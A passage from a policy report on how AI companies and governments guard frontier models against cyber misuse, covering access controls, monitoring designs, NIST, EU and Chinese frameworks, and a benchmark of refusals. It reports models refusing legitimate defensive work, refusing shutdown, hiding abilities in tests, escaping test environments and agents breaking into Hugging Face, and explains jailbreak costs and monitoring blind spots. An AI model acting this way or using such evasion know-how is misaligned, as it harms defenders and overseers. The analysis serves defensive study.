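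These checks can establish who someone is, but their intentions are harder to verify. A criminal may work for a real security company, and an honest employee may later become dishonest. The *Frontier Mitigations* report suggests combining access controls with monitoring for odd behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country. It adds that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate when users handle classified or other sensitive information. In those cases, the company has to rely more on its original decision to approve the user.

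Approved access matters more as the public version becomes more restrictive. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features at first, and that OpenAI planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. The company expected the public safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

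### Fairness and concentrated power

Selective access favours organisations that are already strong. OpenAI considers how much an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity, which is reasonable because one patch from a large software vendor can protect millions of people. But a small hospital that protects only its own patients will look less important by this measure, and it may have nobody with time to apply. The Frontier Model Forum warns that identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. Some security researchers work under pseudonyms because they fear lawsuits or retaliation.

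To address part of this problem, OpenAI committed $1 billion in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. The training and support may matter more than the subsidised access, because a hospital without security staff can't do much with a long list of flaws. The benefit will depend on who receives the help and how many systems they repair.

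The objection that restrictions concentrate power is harder to answer. When a company restricts a model that can break into well-protected systems, its own staff keep access and its managers decide who else gets it. They could favour paying customers, refuse competitors, or give one government an advantage over others. Even fair managers will know some industries and countries much better than others. An applicant who thinks a refusal was unfair may have no independent body to appeal to.

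The main reply is that somebody has to decide who can use the model. Publishing it would also give it to criminals, and withholding it from everyone would leave defenders without a tool that attackers may soon have anyway. A government could choose the users, but that would concentrate power too, and some governments are attackers.

We think this reply justifies a temporary restriction when approved users can repair widely used software before similar models become public, but it is much less convincing as a reason for permanent restrictions. Without revealing a security team's work, companies could make their decisions easier to judge by publishing how many applicants they approve and refuse, broken down by country, sector and size, and by letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

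### Misuse spread over many requests

Approved users and members of the public can both hide an attack by dividing it into small tasks. An attacker might use one account to ask how a login system works, another to request a program that tests passwords, and a third to get help sorting the results. Each request could look innocent on its own. Some attackers also send many variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, a pattern that is obvious only to someone who can see all the attempts.

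When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to look for such patterns. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept because they had relied on "zero data retention", under which the AI company does not store their conversations. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed a compromise. The company had developed it with more than 100 customers and the cloud divisions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had consulted an association whose members include security chiefs from the largest US banks.

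A public beta followed in November, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The system works in four steps:

1. The customer stores its requests and the model's answers in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys.
2. Automated software analyses a moving window of this data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen login details.
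3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains neither the requests nor the answers.
4. The customer's security staff collect the alert and investigate.

No employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations. The software can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to enter a database the user never mentioned.

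This design should work well when a criminal has stolen an employee's account, since the employer will want to know. It looks weaker when the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the attacker. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations, so protection against malicious customers depends heavily on how carefully it checks them. Attacks spread over several companies' accounts may also be harder to detect if each company stores its data separately.

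OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined signal. OpenAI would learn if a customer was itself an attacker, whereas Anthropic's alerts go directly to the customer. Customers may prefer Anthropic's arrangement for this reason.

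### How new cases change safeguards

AI companies publish reports on misuse they have detected. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions. Pogorelec uses this case to illustrate why checking requests one at a time isn't enough.

The case may have come too late to affect the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced the same month, but Anthropic's account shows that observed misuse did influence the safeguard. The company says it had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the preceding months, some of it involving stolen business accounts, and it gives attacks spread over many sessions and accounts as its reason for keeping data.

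OpenAI tests each new version against the jailbreaks, or tricks for bypassing safeguards, that it found in earlier rounds of testing. It also runs a round-the-clock rapid-response team and is working with other companies on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks. Developers can also search stored conversations for attacks that their filters missed.

Shared catalogues let companies learn from attacks on other companies. MITRE ATLAS lists example cases and possible mitigations alongside each technique for attacking AI systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 list starts with prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process. A developer can turn such an entry into a test for its own product. Because both catalogues mostly cover attacks on AI,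 they are less useful against a fraudster who uses a chatbot normally.

It is hard to show that a particular entry has changed a company's safeguards. OpenAI's account of how it prepared Astra mentions neither ATLAS nor OWASP. The link is clearer for an older MITRE catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists types of software error. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Meta's CodeShield checks model-written code for these types of error.

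### Which surveys companies credit

Evidence that surveys influence mitigation is weakest for the thresholds themselves. OpenAI based its decision about Astra on benchmarks and expert tests, and drew on the Hugging Face break-in when it designed the safeguards, but it cited no survey of threats. Google DeepMind has not documented any link between its catalogue of 12,000 attempts at misuse and its threshold. In their public statements, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind do not seem to credit a survey for the level of any threshold. Their staff have very likely read the surveys, and a company could easily document any connection by listing the studies and incidents behind each threshold.

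Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, says that MIT's taxonomy shaped its control mappings, which link risks to the safeguards an organisation can adopt. This documented influence affects how Credo AI's customers organise their safeguards, but it doesn't determine when the developer of a powerful model must add them.

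## Guidance, law and public assessments by governments

AI companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in 2026. Governments try to make this process more consistent with voluntary guidance, binding law and public reviews of the evidence. They often publish drafts and invite comments, so outsiders can sometimes see why a text changed.

### NIST's guidelines on misuse

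The US guidance that deals most directly with misuse is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines. The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released this second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed the government to write such guidelines. The draft also cited an AI statute and a national security memorandum as its basis, and NIST kept the comment period open until 15 March.

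NIST's guidelines cover weapons, cyberattacks and harmful content, such as child abuse material and sexual images of real people made without consent. They are mainly for the company that first develops a model, because it knows the model best and can act earliest. The guidelines set seven objectives, and the last column of the table applies them to the flaw-finding model.

| Objective | What the developer does | Example |
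|---|---|---|
| Identify misuse risk | Lists possible attackers, the steps they must complete and the harm | A criminal group must find a flaw, write an exploit and reach many machines |
| Plan | Matches expected abilities to safeguards and sets aside time for them | The company designs identity checks before training the model |
| Protect the model | Guards it against thieves and dishonest staff | Two employees must approve any access to the parameters |
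| Measure the risk | Tests the model's abilities and attacks its safeguards | Hired hackers try to get an exploit despite the refusals |
| Mitigate before deployment | Estimates residual risk and limits or delays release if it is too high | Maintainers of widely used programs get the model first |
| Monitor and respond | Looks for misuse and protects outsiders who report problems | Staff close an account that is attacking a stranger's network |
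| Disclose | Publishes its methods, test results and incidents | The company reports the attack to an incident database |

The first objective requires a survey, in the broad sense of a systematic collection of evidence. NIST asks developers to study "proxy models", which are models already in use with abilities similar to those of the planned one. They should find out how often people misused these models, how useful they were for harmful or dual-use tasks, and how well their safeguards worked. Developers then use real data, case studies or expert opinion to describe likely attackers. NIST doesn't ask for search terms or inclusion rules, so a company could meet the objective with a fairly careless search.

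For each type of attacker, the developer estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, compared with what the attacker could do using existing tools. NIST also suggests recording how earlier predictions compared with what happened. Few company frameworks seem to do this, and it would be one of the easiest ways to improve them. If a company predicted almost no misuse of its last model and then closed thousands of accounts for misuse, it would have good reason to distrust its next prediction.

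### Testing with a margin for error

NIST recommends starting with cheap tests. If these suggest that the model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer may not need expensive ones. If they are inconclusive or show a possible danger, the developer should run more realistic tests. A cheap test can replace expensive ones only if it is no harder than the real attack, since a model that fails a harder test may still be able to help with the attack.

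NIST applies the same reasoning to red teams, the people who try to get past a model's safeguards. They often work on a harmless substitute for the real goal, and NIST wants the substitute to be no harder to achieve than the harm itself. If a red team can't get the model to write an exploit for a simple, well-known flaw, that is some evidence that criminals would fail with a harder one. Failure at a task that few criminals would ever need to complete would prove little.

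A red team usually has less time than attackers. NIST suggests compensating by giving the team extra access to the model or dividing its task into smaller parts. NIST also advises developers to leave a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate before release and the risk they expect in the real world, where attackers may keep learning how to misuse the model. The margin should be larger when the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain, but NIST doesn't specify a size. Some published estimates for cybercrime could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so a margin of 20 or 30 per cent would be far too small for a decision based on one of them.

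NIST's strictest advice is for developers who rely on keeping a model confidential to prevent misuse. It recommends that they develop the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and that they adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. This would apply to any model that a company reserves for approved users, because checking each maintainer's identity does little to prevent misuse if a criminal group can copy the model's parameters.

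NIST describes safeguards as often "underdeveloped and brittle" and says that few methods exist for testing whether they would be adequate in real conditions. Guidance of this kind can improve the evidence behind a decision, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could therefore follow all seven objectives, obtain the same test results and still disagree about whether to release the same model.

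NIST also kept the revoked order's definition, which covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while acknowledging that people can misuse many smaller, specialised models. Many of the biological design tools that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe catalogued are probably too small or too specialised to meet that definition.

One of NIST's examples was to release a model to a limited audience first, for instance by working with security professionals to fix bugs before making the model widely available. Anthropic did something similar 15 months later with Claude Mythos Preview. It may have taken the idea from NIST, but the similarity doesn't show that it did, because computer security already had a long tradition of telling maintainers about a flaw before telling everyone else.

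### What public comments changed

The influence of comments on NIST's own text is better documented. In NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency credits more than 70 experts from industry, academia and civil society with improving the first draft, which came out in July 2024. The second draft made five main changes:

- a new appendix on how to measure misuse risk;
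- separate appendices on cyber risks and on chemical and biological risks;
- more emphasis on marginal risk;
- advice adapted to developers of open-weight models;
- advice for other organisations that handle AI models, such as cloud companies and app stores.

NIST's announcement doesn't link changes to individual commenters, so it shows that the comments as a whole had an influence, but not whether any one group's did.

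The changes on marginal risk and open-weight models are related. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't close a user's account or recall a dangerous version, so if NIST had asked every developer for the same controls, it would in effect have advised against publishing capable models. Under a marginal-risk approach, the developer can instead compare its model with what attackers already have. NIST still warns that developers have very few options for withdrawing a model once its parameters are widely available, and suggests offering it through an online service first to observe its effects.

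NIST's advice extends beyond AI developers. Cloud companies can protect the model parameters they store, and websites that host models can look for versions altered for misuse. Platforms may carry a model's output without running the model, so NIST asks them to share information about misuse too. Members of the public can report incidents to the police or to a database. In the phishing example, NIST suggests that AI developers work with other companies, such as the email provider, to improve fraud filters.

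Outsiders can compare NIST's two drafts line by line, but they can't examine the White House's framework for evaluating frontier models because officials decided not to release it, according to *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test for dangerous hacking ability could help someone train a model to pass or fail it. But officials could say what kinds of evidence they used without revealing the test questions.

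### NIST's two broader profiles

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, covers much more than misuse. Its 12 risks include access to information about weapons, invented facts, privacy breaches and environmental damage. The profile lists the risks that each suggested action addresses, which many documents in the MIT collection don't do for their mitigations.

The Profile is a good starting point for an organisation that wants general guidance on using AI responsibly. Someone deciding whether to release a model that writes exploits needs the more detailed guidance in AI 800-1, which covers, for example, how to choose a red team and what to do if a criminal might steal the model.

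In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of a third document, the Cyber AI Profile. It adapts the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI and separates three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. A hospital would have to do all three. It must stop outsiders from manipulating its chatbot, it could use AI to sort security alerts, and it needs to prepare staff for convincing phishing messages, which a more secure chatbot would not prevent.

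This Profile is mainly for organisations that have to defend themselves, whereas AI 800-1 is mainly for AI developers. The distinction matters because much of the protection against AI-enabled crime, such as installing patches and checking unusual payments, is outside developers' control.

### A test case for marginal risk

In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, used marginal risk to assess whether the government should restrict open-weight models, whose parameters are widely available. It wrote the report under Executive Order 14110, which called for advice on these models. NTIA compared their risks and benefits with those of closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions at the time, or to rule them out in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of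 particular risks, and act if the evidence warranted it.

NTIA cited the paper on open foundation models in which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the six-step assessment of marginal risk. This is one of the clearer cases of documented influence, although a citation doesn't prove that NTIA would have concluded differently without the paper.

The conclusion was reasonable given the models of mid-2024, and Kapoor and colleagues had found most existing studies incomplete. But waiting for evidence is riskier for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer can restrict a closed model the same day it proves dangerous, whereas thousands of people may have copies of an open-weight model by the time researchers show that it greatly helps attackers. Collecting evidence first therefore works best if testing takes place before publication and officials have decided in advance which results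 would make them act.

Later evidence that open-weight models can be strong at finding software flaws means that a government can't keep relying on NTIA's 2024 judgement about marginal risk without repeating the comparison. The evidence doesn't prove that NTIA should have recommended restrictions, because defenders use the same models and a US rule wouldn't have bound developers in China.

### What European law requires

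The European Union has gone further than the United States in making such assessments compulsory. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could seriously affect the whole EU market. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

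A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every provider of such a model has to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Providers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. For each of the four, they define levels of risk in advance, estimate which level the model has reached, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They write this up in a framework and in a report on each model, which they send to the EU's AI Office. They generally also need outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

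The Code is voluntary. Most leading US developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does so. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could begin to enforce them with fines a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

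Training computation is easy to measure, which is useful in a law, but is a rough guide to danger. NIST notes that computing power, the amount of training data and the number of parameters have an "uncertain relationship" to a model's abilities and potential for misuse. A company can also make a finished model better at hacking by giving it better tools, without much more training. The EU partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate models below the limit.

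The Code lets companies decide much for themselves, including where each level of risk begins and how much risk is acceptable. Two providers could therefore set different levels for the same kind of cyberattack. But a European provider has to explain its choice to a regulator that can demand information and impose a fine, while a company that follows NIST's guidelines doesn't have to do so to anyone.

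### A template based on the Code

European law also shapes what companies write elsewhere. METR (2025) published a sample safety framework that companies may copy freely. It draws mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter, but also on METR's comparison of company policies and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks.

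METR's comparison, a survey of existing frameworks, had a documented influence on this template. The template could also spread the weaknesses of the policies METR compared.

METR doesn't regard the template as state of the art or think it reduces risks to acceptable levels. METR also says that it would recommend something different if there were no legal requirements, and that the template may not fully comply with those requirements. These caveats are a reason not to treat a complete set of documents as proof that a model is safe.

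### China's way of pairing risks with countermeasures

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) arranges risks and safeguards more systematically than most Western documents. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It was published in September 2026, following versions in 2024 and 2025. The framework is guidance, intended to build agreement on good practice.

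It divides risks into three classes and sets out technical countermeasures for each class in the same order:

| Class of risk | Where the risk comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing equipment | Someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards |
| Application | Mistakes, misuse or attacks when people use AI | An attacker with little skill gives instructions in ordinary language and the AI carries out a complex cyberattack |
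| Derivative | Wider effects on society and the environment | AI escapes human control |

The framework then sets out measures for the government and industry as a whole, including supervised trials of new technology. It ends with separate advice for model developers, application builders, operators and users.

This arrangement makes it easy to check that every class of risk has some countermeasure. But the classes are broad. "Application risks" include both cyberattacks and robots that injure people, so having countermeasures for that class doesn't show that any of them would stop a particular attack.

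TC260 also grades risks differently from AI companies. It considers the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and how widely people use it, whereas a company's capability threshold normally covers only the system's intelligence. Counting users makes sense for fraud or manipulation, where a modest effect on each of a hundred million people could do a lot of damage. It is less suitable for biological weapons, since a single user could be enough to do serious harm.

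TC260 expects AI to upset the balance between hackers and defenders. It warns that defences based on fixed rules and known samples risk "structural" failure as attacks become more automated and adaptable, and that countries or organisations with less advanced AI may fall behind. It sees risks in both closed and open models. Outsiders can't easily inspect or adjust the safety rules of closed models, while open models can lose their safeguards, and their developers can't repair every copy at once.

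Some entries reflect China's own interests. The framework lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply chain risk, while the US government would call them a safeguard. It also classifies tricking a model into producing illegal information as an attack. In China, illegal information includes a good deal of political speech, so the same filter could block both a phishing message and criticism of the government.

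The evidence behind the new material is only partly traceable. One panel describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports but doesn't name the reports there. The last case closely resembles the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the framework came out. That incident quite plausibly influenced the text, and a reference would have shown whether it did.

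### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also commission reviews that set no rules. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which began after the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominate members of a panel that advises the writers, who make the final decisions about the contents.

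These public assessments summarise existing research instead of reporting new experiments. Much AI research comes out before peer review, so they can't rely on journals alone. The interim report of 2024 listed signs of a good source, such as a clear account of its methods and a fair discussion of objections. This approach is sensible for a fast-moving subject, but it requires judgement, so another team couldn't repeat the selection exactly, whereas it could with a systematic review.

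The report doesn't recommend policies, which probably helps countries with very different laws to support it, and it keeps scientific questions somewhat apart from decisions about how much risk to accept. This also limits its use to someone writing a framework, because it can show that a safeguard often fails, but not whether a government should require it anyway or how many legitimate users a restriction should be allowed to inconvenience.

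Bengio, who chaired the report, also chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. The report's evidence therefore quite likely influenced the Code, though his role in both doesn't prove it. The overlap also means that agreement between the report and the Code supports each of them less than it would if different people had written them. The report's influence on later surveys is easier to show, since the MIT researchers included the 2025 edition in their collection of mitigations.

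### The proposal for AI hazard levels

In the United States, several groups have tried to persuade Congress to replace voluntary guidance with law. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

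Another proposal is stricter. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is a short, unsigned document that would treat AI much like nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. It argues that companies currently decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It has three parts:

- **Hazard levels.** NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.
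- **Examiners inside companies.** Federal staff would work at the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would check safeguards during development, and would stay out of content moderation and business decisions.
- **Rules for military AI.** Contractors would have to assess risks, allow independent tests and disclose known problems. Those that knowingly hid serious risks, or recklessly ignored warning signs, could face civil liability and penalties.

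The same model can now reach one company's threshold and not another's, and each company chooses its own safeguards. A common scale would fix this weakness, and published levels would let a buyer or a court compare companies directly. The proposal doesn't specify how many levels there would be or what ability would put a model in each, so the agencies would still have to do the hardest work.

The comparison with nuclear and biological safety also has limits. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and what an accident could do, and a facility can lower its category by keeping less. Biosafety levels prescribe laboratory practices and equipment for work with particular germs. Both systems depend on physical material staying in one place, whereas people can copy an AI model, and containment cannot apply to parameters that a developer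 has already published. A model can also become more dangerous after it has been classified, because users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so examiners would have to reclassify models regularly.

A hazard scale could also handle dual use badly, because the models best at finding flaws would receive the highest level, and software maintainers need those models most. The proposal acknowledges that the same models could help cure diseases or build weapons, but it has no rule on which doctors, scientists or security teams should have access. If hardly anyone could use a model at the strictest level, defenders would lose its help while attackers waited for a similar model from another country. The agencies could avoid this by setting conditions for trusted access at each level.

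Six months is also a short time to set good levels. Officials could use many recorded incidents to set levels for hacking, but there are hardly any for biological weapons made with AI. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a threshold for these weapons. The agencies might do better with classified information, but then outsiders could not check their levels, just as they cannot check the White House's threshold. The proposal cites no studies, only whistleblowers, near misses and unnamed experts.

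The examiners may be the most useful part of the proposal, because they could see test failures and internal incidents that companies don't publish. Experience with banks suggests access isn't enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. AI examiners would need the authority to delay a release as well as the skill to recognise a bad one. The proposal doesn't specify whether they would have that authority.

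## What tests show about whether the safeguards work

Anyone who decides on a release, whether a company's managers or a federal examiner, has to judge how well the model's safeguards work. That takes four measurements:

- the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop;
- the share of legitimate requests that they wrongly stop;
- the effort someone needs to defeat them;
- the harm they prevent in the world.

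Most studies measure the first two, because researchers only have to send a model a list of requests and count the refusals. Measuring effort takes skilled attackers and a lot of time. Prevented harm is hard to measure because researchers rarely know what blocked users did next.

A model that refused everything would stop every harmful request, so a refusal rate means little without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the two in an index that gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes the answers easy to mark, but it leaves out most of the requests that make dual use difficult.

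### CyberDualEval

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested those harder requests in software security. A maintainer who hears about a flaw often asks for a proof of concept, a small input that makes the program misbehave, to confirm the flaw and later check the patch. A criminal may want the same file as the first step towards an attack, and may use exactly the same words to ask for it.

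The benchmark contains 430 software flaws, and for each one the model receives separate requests to explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit. For a flaw in the programming language PHP, for example, the explanation describes an error that the code handles badly, the proof of concept crashes the program, and the exploit gives the attacker control of a server.

Saebo and colleagues count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept vary, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. At level 1, the file only shows that the flaw exists, and an expert would need to do major new research to attack with it. At level 4, almost anyone could use it after changing a detail such as a command. Levels 1 and 2 count as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gives 587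 safe requests and 703 risky ones in total.

The ratings seem to measure danger. When the researchers gave an open-weight DeepSeek model a working level 4 proof of concept, it built a full exploit for 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without one. But any two experts gave the same rating only 52.5 per cent of the time, and in more than one in six pairs of ratings they disagreed about whether the request was safe. A model can hardly be expected to separate safe requests from unsafe ones where experts disagree.

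Saebo and colleagues tested seven closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and three open-weight models. The table gives results for some of these models and, for comparison, a fixed rule. The last column covers only the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically.

| Model or rule | Safe requests refused | Risky requests refused | Risky requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
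| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | All | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 45% | All | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | All | None |
| Three open-weight models | Almost none | Almost none | 59–64% |
| Rule: explain flaws, but never demonstrate them | 27% | All | None |

Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including all 157 for low-risk proofs of concept. Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answers to the share of risky requests it refuses, then subtracting 1. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. The fixed rule, which needs no judgement about individual requests, scores 0.733, higher than the best model, GPT-6 Astra, which scored 0.724.

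The other two closed models answered some requests for proofs of concept but were poor at telling low-risk requests from high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4 per cent of the low-risk requests and 13 per cent of the high-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk requests (93 per cent) than of the high-risk ones (76 per cent).

Each model attempted each request only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The labels are also debatable, because an authorised penetration tester may need an exploit. In addition, 135 of the flaws come from a public database of exploits, so help with those would add little risk. We trust the benchmark as evidence of how well AI systems distinguish between requests, but not as an estimate of the damage their answers would cause.

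### What wrong refusals cost

Saebo and colleagues cite a case from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and leading models refused to help Hugging Face's staff with critical defensive work. The staff switched to open-weight models that they hosted themselves. An attacker who already uses such a model does not face these refusals.

Explaining the purpose of a request doesn't reliably help. On a subset of 50 flaws, Saebo and colleagues added a legitimate reason to each request, such as work for a company's security team. Opus 5.5 answered 53 per cent of the safe requests without a reason and between 37 and 51 per cent with one, depending on the reason. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer of the risky requests when they included a reason. Anyone can type a reason, so it is weak evidence of the user's purpose, which is a good argument for trusted access.

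Safeguards can also affect people who don't work in security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), from a software blog, reports that Anthropic published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same parameters but different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. According to a footnote, the gap was due to cyber safeguards that intervened on tasks unrelated to hacking.

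### Evidence for each safeguard

Most of the evidence for training-data filtering comes from research on open-weight models, including the paper *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Researchers remove dangerous material before training, then train the finished model on harmful examples to see whether it acquires the missing ability. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering can resist this kind of tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and errors are hard to avoid in huge multilingual collections of text.

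OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that refusal training has improved, but even that model complied with about one in twelve of the trick requests for help with hacking. Developers often train models to resist known attacks, but attackers keep finding new methods. Bengio and colleagues call this a "cat and mouse" game. Members of the public submitted more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models to one project.

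More capable models aren't necessarily better protected. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government in December 2025, found that differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

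CyberDualEval provides some of the most detailed figures on monitoring. The company's automated filters produced 99.5 per cent of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, either by blocking the request or by passing it to another model. The benchmark therefore shows little about how well these models would refuse by themselves. It also suggests that companies could correct much of the excessive caution by adjusting the filters, without retraining the models.

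Some filters acted late. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate, but Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (small pieces of text) before a refusal. In 12 refused tasks, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its files. Counting only refusals would have classed these tasks as successes for the safeguard.

There is also evidence that monitoring catches misuse by real users. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* discusses Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, which includes several attempts to use the company's models for biological research that could be put to harmful use. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case and strengthened its defences. But the report covers only misuse that the company noticed, so nobody can calculate a detection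 rate from it. A company could estimate one by having a red team imitate misuse on ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and counting how many of those accounts the staff catch.

Access control has the least direct evidence. A good test would measure how many impostors pass a company's identity checks and how many genuine defenders fail them. Researchers can more easily measure how much time a restriction gives defenders. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Reserving a model for approved defenders is therefore likely to give them a shorter head start than it used to.

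### The effort needed to defeat a safeguard

The AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to get past safeguards by asking its experts to pose as attackers. They look for a single method that makes a model answer many kinds of harmful request, and they have found one for every system they have tested. Finding a method that worked for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Companies had added several layers of protection between the two releases.

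A novice would probably need much longer than an expert. The Institute also warns that an answer to a harmful request may be wrong, or too technical for a novice to use. But biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and the experts often got answers to other harmful requests much more easily.

Another way to measure effort is by cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model, but those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. An attacker who meets a strong safeguard can switch to a weaker model, so one company's good result may prevent little harm overall.

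Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt at an attack succeeds. In November 2026 this was 5.7 per cent for chemical misuse of Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Attackers can try repeatedly, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once 69 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 25 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and companies can close suspicious accounts. A low success rate would give much more protection if the company closed accounts after three failed attacks.

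Some safeguard failures also matter more than others. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a way to rate them in November 2026. The ratings would depend on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the method works and how easy it is to use. The proposal resembles the scoring system that security teams already use for software flaws. Such ratings could let a company fix the worst failures first and help outsiders distinguish failures that produce a rude answer from those that provide help with a weapon.

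### Combining safeguards

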